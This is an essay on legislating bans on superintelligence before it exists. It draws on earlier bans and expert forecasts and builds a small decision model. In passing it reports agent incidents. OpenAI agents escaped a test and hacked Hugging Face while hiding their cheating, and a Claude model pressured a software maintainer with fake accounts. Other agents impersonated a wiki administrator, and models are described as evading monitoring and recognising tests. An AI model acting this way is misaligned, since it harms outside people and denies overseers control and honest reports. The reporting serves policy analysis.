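# Banning AI capabilities before anyone knows whether they can be built: lessons from weather warfare, human cloning and heritable gene editing

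## What does it mean to ban a capability that may not be possible?

In September 2026 legislators in Washington and London introduced bills to outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, and experts disagree about whether anyone can. Few laws forbid a technology before it works, as these bills would. Governments have written such laws before, against weather warfare, human cloning and heritable gene editing, and much of the evidence on the drawbacks of early bans and how long they last comes from those cases.

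Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill on 8 September. It was drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the American bill on 23 September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Neither bill had good prospects. Sobel's was a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister to back it, but that the government thought a ban was the wrong approach. In the week the American bill was unveiled, President Trump described superintelligence as a race the United States had to win.

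One objection to the bills, that they would ban something that doesn't exist, predates them. In July, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford, answered a call for a treaty with the line "You can't ban something that doesn't exist", the subtitle of Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. The theme returned in October, when Welborn (2026), in *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn’t Exist*, reposted a column by Jordan Schachtel that contrasted believers in "unproven theory" with people "grounded in reality". Del Schlangen made almost the opposite complaint, that the ban would cover existing AI, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The American bill also covers systems with traits that could lead to superintelligence, and its sponsors had described today's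 models as having some of those traits.

Both complaints can be true of the same text. A law against something that does not exist has to attach to something that does.

### The terms

A preemptive ban is one that a government adopts before anyone has shown that the banned thing works, or before anyone uses it. A capability is what a system or technique can do. A bomb is an object, bombing a city is an act, and the power to destroy a city is a capability. Most bans cover objects or acts, because inspectors and courts can identify them. A capability can be observed only when someone tests or uses it, which makes it awkward to legislate about even when nobody doubts that it is real.

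AI adds a difficulty of its own, because developers discover much of what a model can do by testing it after they have trained it. A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules written by hand. During training, computers adjust billions of internal numbers until the program does well on examples and tasks.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which systems count changes every few months. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told Parliament that frontier models increasingly complete long and complex tasks with little human involvement once the task is set. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, cited tests by the AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates such models, showing that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could reliably finish had doubled every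 five months since late 2024.

Superintelligence lies beyond that frontier, and is usually defined as beyond artificial general intelligence (AI that equals human reasoning) too. The bills define it differently. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches people across a broad range of tasks, which is a lower bar than the usual one. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines it without reference to how intelligent it is, as a system that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

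Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, with little human direction. It might take frontier AI to superintelligence quickly, because each generation of models would help to build the next, a loop called recursive self-improvement. Some of this is already happening. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that models from the AI company Anthropic were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that the use of AI in research and development explained most of the speed-up. Schlangen, who cites the estimate in Reason, also reports that Casar now wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone.

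### Four disputes that people run together

The claim that a capability doesn't exist can begin several arguments. A feasibility dispute is a disagreement among experts over whether, when or how a capability can be achieved. Whether the capability would cause the harm people fear is a separate question, and someone can be confident about either one while doubting the other.

Kaplan doubts that superintelligence is possible, or even that the word means much. He argues first that intelligence is a subjective judgement, more like beauty than height, so ranking machines against people on it is pointless. Passing the bar exam, for example, doesn't make a program fit to practise law. Second, he argues that improvement eventually reaches a limit. A programmer can cut the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but can never make the page arrive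 before the user asks for it. In January 2026 a minister also told the House of Lords that both the definition of superintelligence and "whether it is achievable" were matters of debate, according to the transcript at Westminster Brief.

Neither argument shows that superintelligence is impossible. A statute can name tasks or effects instead of relying on the word "intelligence", as ControlAI's draft does. The browser example shows that a ceiling exists, but not that it is anywhere near human ability, and superintelligence could exist under a finite ceiling if it were high enough.

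Legislators still need to know whom the law would affect if Kaplan is right. No court would ever convict anyone of building a superintelligence. But ControlAI's draft also makes it an offence to work on improving certain AI skills, such as breaking into computer networks, because it treats those skills as signs that superintelligence is near. Security researchers would have to comply with that clause whether or not Kaplan is right.

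People who agree that a technology can be built may still disagree by decades about when. Lord Leong, speaking for the government in February 2026, told the Lords that some experts believe AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A few days earlier, on 29 January, peers had discussed a precedent that suits a much longer wait. In 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to examine the ethics of human embryology, and her committee proposed banning experiments that kept an embryo alive past fourteen days. At the time, no laboratory could keep one alive for nearly that long. One speaker in the January debate thought superintelligence was at the same stage (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

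The comparison holds only if superintelligence is a long way off. Warnock's committee began work in 1982 and reported in 1984, and Parliament passed the resulting statute in 1990. At the same pace, a government that started in 2026 would have its law in 2034. That would be in time if superintelligence arrived in 2050, but not if it arrived in 2030.

Whether a law targets the right thing depends on how the capability would be built and what that would cost, and people disagree about both. In March 2026 Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress enacts safeguards against the dangers of AI. As a way of preventing superintelligence, it rests on a guess that building one would require many more data centres. If automated AI research finds ways to get far more out of the chips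 already running, the moratorium would halt construction without preventing superintelligence. Conversely, Kaplan points out that a large data centre may be streaming films or mining bitcoin. Cost also affects enforcement, because regulators can easily find a handful of companies spending tens of billions of dollars, but not a few hundred groups spending a thousandth as much.

Harm is the one dispute in which the two sides cite the same event. In July 2026 more than a thousand AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a test environment at OpenAI, a leading AI company, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for answers to the assignment OpenAI had given them. Kaplan, writing the day after the news broke, took the episode as evidence that AI has no aims of its own, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards and asked for advanced hacking, and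 the system finished the job and reported back. Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presented it as a loss of control that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover.

Details that came out later are hard to reconcile with Kaplan's account. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. So a system can do what its operators forbade whether or not it has aims of its own. Sobel's "entity in its own right" that seizes control of infrastructure would go much further, and the July episode does not establish whether more capable systems would do that.

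If the danger comes from what people order AI to do, legislators can restrict those orders, and Kaplan wants such limits on "what we are permitted to do with AI". But if the system itself is dangerous, rules about its use come too late, and the law has to apply to the people building it.

Critics of the bills take different positions on these disputes. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected that a ban would forgo medical breakthroughs and cost reductions, which assumes that much more capable AI will arrive and will work (ITIF, 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is open to a pause that lasts for years and wants a federal AI agency, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, he rejected a permanent ban on research into superhuman AI as too broad and too focused on hypothetical risks (Marcus, 2026). A legislator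 who wants to answer Kaplan, ITIF or Marcus with an amendment needs to consider their objections separately.

### What a law can restrict, and by what instrument

A legislature that wants to stop a capability can step in at several points between the first idea and the final act.

| Layer | What the law forbids | What stays lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Particular acts, such as designing a virus with an AI system | Building, owning and selling the system |
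| Deployment | Putting the system into service, for customers or inside the developer's own company | Building and testing it |
| Development | Building it | Studying the science behind it |
| Research | Investigations likely to lead to it | Work that leads elsewhere |
| Public funding | Spending state money on it | The same work at private expense |

British policy falls mostly in the top row. Lord Wood of Anfield restated it in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer of 28 September, saying that existing regulators deal with most AI systems "at the point of use". That approach suits the danger Kaplan describes. It would have done little about the OpenAI agents, which did their damage during a test, before any customer was involved.

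The dispute over whether superintelligence can be built matters most for bans on developing it or on research towards it, because these restrict people from the day they take effect, while a ban on using or deploying it restricts no one until someone has it. Most of the people restricted by the earlier-stage bans will have other purposes in mind. Under ControlAI's draft, they could not argue in their defence that the work was an adjunct to research for those other purposes.

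The choice of instrument is partly separate from the choice of layer. A treaty binds the states that join it, and each state normally needs its own law to bind companies and laboratories. A statute binds everyone within one country's jurisdiction and nobody outside it. A funding condition restricts what public money can fund. Since 1996, for example, the US Congress has refused federal money for research that destroys human embryos while leaving privately funded laboratories free to do it.

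A moratorium is a prohibition meant to be temporary, ending on a set date or when stated conditions are met. Some texts that use the word "prohibition" are moratoriums by this definition. For example, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, joined technology leaders in calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support. Sanders's Senate office (2026) quoted their call in the draft of the data centre bill.

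A licence puts the burden of proof on the applicant, who must satisfy a regulator before the activity becomes lawful. Marcus prefers wording by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, under which developers could build more powerful general systems only after demonstrating to an independent authority, with high assurance, that adequate control and oversight exist. Marcus argues that only another act of Congress could undo a permanent ban, whereas a licence gives companies a standard to work towards. A licence differs less from a ban if nobody knows how to meet that standard. The Sanders-Casar bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence, a moratorium on other advanced AI, and a system of approvals once a new federal department has written its rules.

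### Three earlier bans

Governments have already legislated in the middle of a feasibility dispute at least three times, and the dispute came out differently each time.

In the mid-twentieth century, many scientists and soldiers thought weather control was plausible, and the United States seeded clouds over Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War to wash out enemy supply routes. In 1977 states began signing a treaty against hostile manipulation of the environment. Almost fifty years later, nobody can control the weather on a strategic scale, such as by steering a hurricane at an enemy or imposing a drought on one.

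Reproductive cloning means creating a cloned embryo to produce a child. Governments rushed to outlaw it after scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult sheep's cell. At the time, no one knew whether the method would work in people. The method has since worked in many other mammals, including monkeys, but there has been no confirmed birth of a cloned human.

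Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so that descendants inherit the change. Many countries banned it before anyone had a tool precise enough to try it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos.

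## What do experts still disagree about in frontier AI?

We now largely know whether the capabilities in those three cases can be built. In frontier AI, experts still disagree, and the question differs by capability. Superintelligence does not exist, and they disagree about whether it can be built and when it will be. Automated AI research has begun, but they disagree about how far it will go. AI agents have already escaped test environments and attacked outside systems, but it is still unclear whether a more capable system could escape permanently and what it would do then.

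### Can anyone build a superintelligence?

Few of the best-known researchers flatly deny that superintelligence can be built. In the House of Lords' *Superintelligent AI Debate* of January 2026, Lord Tarassenko described where four of them stand. He put Geoffrey Hinton nearest the "cliff edge" of superintelligence and Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, furthest from it. He placed Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in between. By his account, even LeCun holds only that superintelligence is a long way off.

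In Persuasion, Kaplan argues that nobody can rank machines against people. He cites the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued in 1983 that people have several intelligences, such as linguistic, spatial and musical. Google DeepMind has proposed a scale that partly avoids this problem by rating narrow and general ability separately. As Tarassenko described it, the scale has five levels, from matching an unskilled person to outperforming everyone. By that measure, AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is already superhuman narrow AI. Tarassenko said in January that general AI was still on the lowest level.

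Kaplan's point about the bar exam is fair for any test whose questions have known answers. But in 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians do this for a living, so nobody can dismiss it as exam technique. The proofs show that AI can do first-rate original work in one field, but whether the same systems have the general ability to do something like run a hospital is still an open question.

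Kaplan concedes more about self-improvement than his conclusion suggests. He calls it "entirely feasible" that AI systems will improve themselves step by step without human help, but denies that this would be new or could get out of control. Programs have helped write programs since Fortran and other early high-level languages, which turned a few readable lines into many machine instructions. He argues that instructing a chatbot in plain English completes that development, and that a person still specifies what the program should do.

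The comparison with Fortran is incomplete because much of AI research consists of deciding which experiment to run next, and a program that translates Fortran never decides what is worth building. Evaluators can test whether models can make such decisions, and they began to get results in 2026.

### How soon, and by what route?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, argues that it could arrive soon. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note that in five years AI went from programs that could not hold a conversation to models that solve hard exam questions. Another few years at that pace, they argue, could carry it well past people in nearly every domain. They also think recursive self-improvement could lead to far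 more capable systems within months or a few years. Some independent forecasters they cite give median dates between 2028 and 2033 for the automation of AI research, although they accept that it is unclear how far off this is.

LeCun thinks superintelligence will not come from large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, because language is a small part of intelligence and the physical world is too messy to learn from text. He has long favoured a different route, through systems that learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are weak evidence against him, because mathematics is far less messy than the physical world and a computer can check the answer.

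In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a learned society, published a survey of 475 people as part of its report on the future of AI research. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. Most respondents worked in universities, so the figure is a poor guide to what people inside the leading companies expected. The question was also about scaling, and developers no longer rely only on making models bigger. They also train them by trial and error on long tasks and let them use tools, so general intelligence could arrive through these additions even if the doubters are right about scaling.

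Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slow change for a different reason. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building useful products and spreading those products through the economy. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and banks to be at least as slow with AI, since mistakes there can have serious consequences and regulators insist on evidence.

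Their argument is weakest inside an AI company, where engineers don't need a regulator's permission to let a model write code or run experiments and have a strong incentive to try. But research still needs chips and time for experiments, so a bottleneck could appear there too. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team published a list of points they agreed on. Both sides accepted that very strong general AI, if companies developed and deployed it soon, would not be a normal technology. Their remaining disagreement is largely about timing.

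The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, tracks such disagreements through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. When the first results came out in November 2025, the panel had 339 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy. On average, they gave a 23% chance that progress by the end of 2030 would best match the fastest of three scenarios, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. They thought slower progress more likely, but a chance of nearly one in four is high enough for legislators to take seriously.

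Expert forecasts about AI can change quickly. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would outperform humans at every task, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2060. A year later the date was 2047. Close observers have also struggled to forecast even one year ahead. A blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate of the overall speed-up in November was about 2. Scientists had misjudged cloning as well, so confidence and consensus among experts are each weak evidence on their own.

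### Does the improvement compound?

That estimate is the best public evidence on automated AI research, but outsiders cannot check most of what supports it. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers.

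Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They found that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4.

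METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the speed-up. Its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up is much less certain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complicated work.

Anthropic has also estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the figure among the complaints of Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Amodei replied that the work was ordinary business. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated from the company's data that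 Claude would lead its research by mid-2027 and perhaps almost fully automate it by the end of that year. A few months of self-rated data are weak evidence, but they do establish that automated research is no longer hypothetical.

Models do much better when someone has specified the task. By June 2026, agents in a test called MirrorCode could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take a person weeks (METR, 2026). That same month, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5, which it had tested before release, probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. But when METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper limit to what the model could do.

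*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. One widely used measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can usually complete. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a plausible error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If horizons double every five months, an error that large moves the date at which models reach a given horizon by about six months in either direction. That matters a good deal for drafting a law for next year, but hardly at all for the debate over whether superintelligence will ever arrive.

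None of these figures shows whether each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Suppose that AI capability takes 12 months to double, and that each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. The doublings would take 12 months, then 9.6, then about 7.7, and an infinite series of them would take 60 months in total, because 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60. Mathematically, capability would become infinite in five years, though in practice it would first reach a limit like the one in Kaplan's browser example. If each doubling instead takes 25% longer than the last, because good ideas get harder to find or experiments need more chips, progress continues but slows.

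A doubling in a company's pace of research could be part of a continuing acceleration or a one-time boost from AI assistance. Telling the two apart takes several doublings in a row, and METR has about one year of faster progress to examine. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers at the company described "signs of life".

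Specialists disagree about whether Anthropic has already crossed the threshold it set for dramatic acceleration of its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the later assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

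### Would people stay in control?

Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Scher and colleagues expect misalignment because no engineer can adjust a trained model's internal numbers by hand to install a chosen goal, or say with certainty how the model will act in situations unlike its training. Developers have not solved easier problems, such as stopping models from lying to users or cheating on assigned tasks. The hardest problems may appear only when systems are too capable for people to recover from a mistake. Yoshua Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20% in 2023, and Amodei has given a range of 10% to 25%. Both figures are personal judgements, not based on experiments or a track record.

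Kaplan replies that a program that departs from its instructions has a bug, and that even a superintelligent one would wait for input. He adds that computers are easier to understand than before, because anyone can now read a chatbot's working as it interprets a request. Narayanan and Kapoor favor more ordinary precautions, such as restricting a system's access and auditing its actions.

The incidents of 2026 bear on all of these views but don't settle them. In four cases, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Mowshowitz reports that the company also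 wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later walked the letter back.

The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access for its test of Claude Mythos 5, so a misconfiguration cannot explain the model's behaviour. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

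Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person. But he also describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages about their tasks, and impersonated its administrator with a username containing a lookalike Cyrillic letter. A more neutral word would not change that behaviour. Agents have now deceived outsiders and exceeded their limits while doing assigned work, but none of the incidents establishes that they would turn against their developers over a long period to pursue their own goals.

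Anthropic's August risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) starts from the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get round monitoring without leaving signs. This claim matters because finding no evidence of serious misalignment is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden it. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

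METR reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

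Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Their reason for agreeing was the models' limited capability, which protects people only while it lasts, and Anthropic's models were improving quickly.

### What would change their minds?

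An agent that finished its assignment and then pursued something nobody had asked for would be strong evidence against Kaplan's view, especially if it took steps to keep itself running. Breaking rules to complete a task is not strong evidence against it, because he can call that a bug. His view would be better supported if models became much more capable and every escape could still be traced to an assigned task.

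LeCun should reconsider if a system built around a language model learned unfamiliar physical work, such as repairing the plumbing in a house it had never seen, from a little practice. Several more years of progress confined to code, mathematics and text would support him. The strongest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor would come from outside the laboratories. If hospitals or courts reorganised themselves around new models within a year or two of release, diffusion would no longer seem to slow AI's effects.

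Good behaviour in ordinary tests would not reassure Scher and colleagues, because a misaligned model might recognise the test and behave well. They would need something like a method that lets developers choose a model's goals and confirm them from its internal workings, and that keeps working as models improve. Their forecast of short timelines is easier to test. If companies handed more and more research to AI and progress still fell back to its 2024 pace, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would look weak.

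The dispute over compounding could narrow first. A second assessment of Anthropic a year from now would show whether the pace had doubled again, held steady or dropped, if the company let METR publish more of the evidence.

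## When is it better to act before the evidence is in?

A government could wait for that second assessment before restricting anything, or it could act on what it knows now. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this choice the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

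*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting field, concludes that experts may keep disagreeing until events settle the question. If a capability does its damage when it first appears, waiting for them to agree would mean acting too late. But acting unnecessarily also does harm, and simple arithmetic helps compare the two mistakes.

### A small model

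Suppose a government can ban a capability today or wait and see. The choice depends on six quantities:

- p is the chance that the capability is feasible.
- H is the harm to expect if someone builds it without restriction.
- e is the share of that harm that a ban prevents.
- B is the benefit that people forgo if the capability is feasible but illegal.
- C is the collateral cost, meaning what the ban costs in lawful research and use whether or not the capability is possible.
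- d is the chance that, if the capability is feasible, a government that waits will get enough warning to pass the same ban in time.

H, B and C are in the same arbitrary units. H is an average, so a one-in-five chance of a disaster that does 5,000 units of harm counts as 1,000. This keeps uncertainty about harm in H, separate from uncertainty about feasibility, which is in p.

A government that bans now pays C for certain. If the capability is feasible, it also forgoes B and suffers whatever harm the ban fails to prevent. Its expected loss is

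C + p[(1 − e)H + B].

A government that waits loses nothing if the capability is impossible. If the capability is feasible and the warning comes, it passes the ban and bears the same losses as the government that acted early. If no warning comes, it suffers the whole of H. Its expected loss is

pd[C + (1 − e)H + B] + p(1 − d)H.

Banning now is better when the first loss is smaller than the second, which simplifies to

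C(1 − pd) < p(1 − d)(eH − B).

An early ban is better when its expected benefit is greater than the collateral harm it adds. The expected benefit is the chance that the capability is feasible and a government that waits is not warned in time, multiplied by the harm a ban would prevent in that case. The added harm is the collateral harm of banning early, minus the part that a government should expect to cause later anyway if it waits.

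If p = 0.1, d = 0.5, e = 0.5, H = 1,000 and B = 100, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.5 × 400 = 20 and 1 − pd is 0.95, so an immediate ban is better when its collateral loss, C, is below about 21. If C is 10, the expected loss is 70 from banning now and 80.5 from waiting. If C is 30, the losses are 90 and 81.5, so waiting is better. These numbers are invented, so the example shows only how the better choice changes with C.

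| Case | p | d | e | Highest C worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 21 |
| Timely warning is likely | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Feasibility is an even bet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 133 |
| Feasibility is very doubtful | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Feasible, perhaps, but far off | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 4 |
| The ban is weak | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | None |

In the last row, the ban prevents 100 units of harm and forgoes 100 units of benefit, so any collateral cost makes it a net loss. Arguments about superintelligence are mostly about p, but a government that was sure of p could still make a mistake by passing a ban that didn't work. Weather warfare, cloning and gene editing provide some evidence about C and e.

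People who expect superintelligence, but not for decades, are in the fifth row. They may think it quite likely that it can be built and still have little reason to ban it this year, because they expect plenty of warning.

That expectation needs care because a useful warning requires several things to go right. Suppose a government has an 80% chance of noticing the signs, an 80% chance of then having enough time to legislate, and an 80% chance of passing the ban. Multiplying these gives a d of only about 0.51. Noticing the signs may also be getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

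### Does banning the impossible cost nothing?

Some supporters of a ban tell sceptics they have nothing to lose from it. Mowshowitz, who had signed the call for a prohibition along with Hinton and Bengio, made a careful version of this argument in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He pointed out that the statement's most vocal critics did not expect anyone to build superintelligence within the next few years. If they were right, any reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development during those years, because nobody would be doing what it prohibited.

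In the model, someone who is certain that superintelligence is impossible sets p at zero. The right-hand side of the inequality is then zero, and the ban's net effect is a loss of C, the collateral harm. So the argument works only if C is close to zero, which depends on how legislators word the ban and not on superintelligence. In the example, a sceptic who allows a 1% chance of being wrong should accept a collateral harm of about 2, but not 20.

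The bills now proposed would impose burdens even if superintelligence is impossible. The pause on other advanced AI in Sanders and Casar's bill, for example, would bind companies from the start. Some advocates want to go further and restrict research into more efficient algorithms. *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a single 2017 paper started the boom in language models by making it practical to train useful AI on specialised commercial chips. If another breakthrough let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, the page argues, measures against superintelligence would have to become much more onerous and would fail sooner. The page calls this "very bad news, and not what we wish were true", which acknowledges that C is large.

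Kaplan thinks C must be large whatever the drafters intend. He argues in Persuasion that no clear test separates a superintelligent system from an ordinary one, so the only effective ban would stop all related research and take today's frontier systems off the market. That goes too far, since legislators often draw imperfect lines and accept some mistakes on either side. But he is right that a ban with a low C may need different wording from an effective one. A law that covered only the finished superintelligence would have a C near zero because it would restrict almost no one. Its e might also be near zero, because developers could lawfully do everything except the last step, perhaps without knowing which step was the last. Advocates sometimes cite the low C of the narrow ban and the protection of the broad one, but no single text provides both.

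Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, objected to a different part of the statement, the condition about proving safety. Mowshowitz quotes him saying that he could not see how existing research would proceed under that condition, and that he would have kept quiet about a flat "we shouldn't do this ever". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement, was surprised, because he had taken the condition for a concession to people like Ball. Both readings make sense, since a condition for lifting a ban makes it less permanent but also invites regulators to ask for proof from people whose work is nowhere near superintelligence.

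Uncertainty about a law's scope can do harm before anyone enforces the law. Gans (2024), an economist who models AI adoption, cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. That is a large fall for a rule that did not forbid anything. We can't apply the figure to AI, though, because liability is not a ban and patents are only a rough measure of useful work.

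C could also be negative. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks nobody has any idea how to build superintelligence, but he wants governments to intervene anyway. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that companies become careless when they believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race. He blames this belief for the OpenAI experiment that led to the attack on Hugging Face. If a ban stopped such experiments, it would do some good even if p were zero.

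Newport adds that slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would not affect most of AI, since the programs that play games, predict protein shapes and drive cars depend little on large language models. This argument has been weaker since general-purpose models from those two companies began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. Safety rules for testing could also directly address the carelessness he describes, without a law about superintelligence.

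### Keeping options open

The model adds up all losses in the same way, but people can recover from only some of them. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out how this affects decisions such as whether to build on wild land. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam worth 60. The wild valley is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, and ecologists will know which in a year. Its average value is 50, so a government that had to make a final choice now would build. If the government waits, half the time it learns that the valley is worth 100 and keeps it, and half the time it learns that the valley is worth 0 and builds the dam, for an average of 80. Waiting is therefore better unless the year's delay loses more than 20. Economists call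 this extra value of keeping the choice open *quasi-option value*. It exists because flooding the valley is permanent, while a government that waits can still build the dam later.

For AI, an irreversible loss like the flooding of the valley could be a system copying itself beyond anyone's reach. The possibility of such a loss is a reason to act earlier than we would if we relied only on the model's averages.

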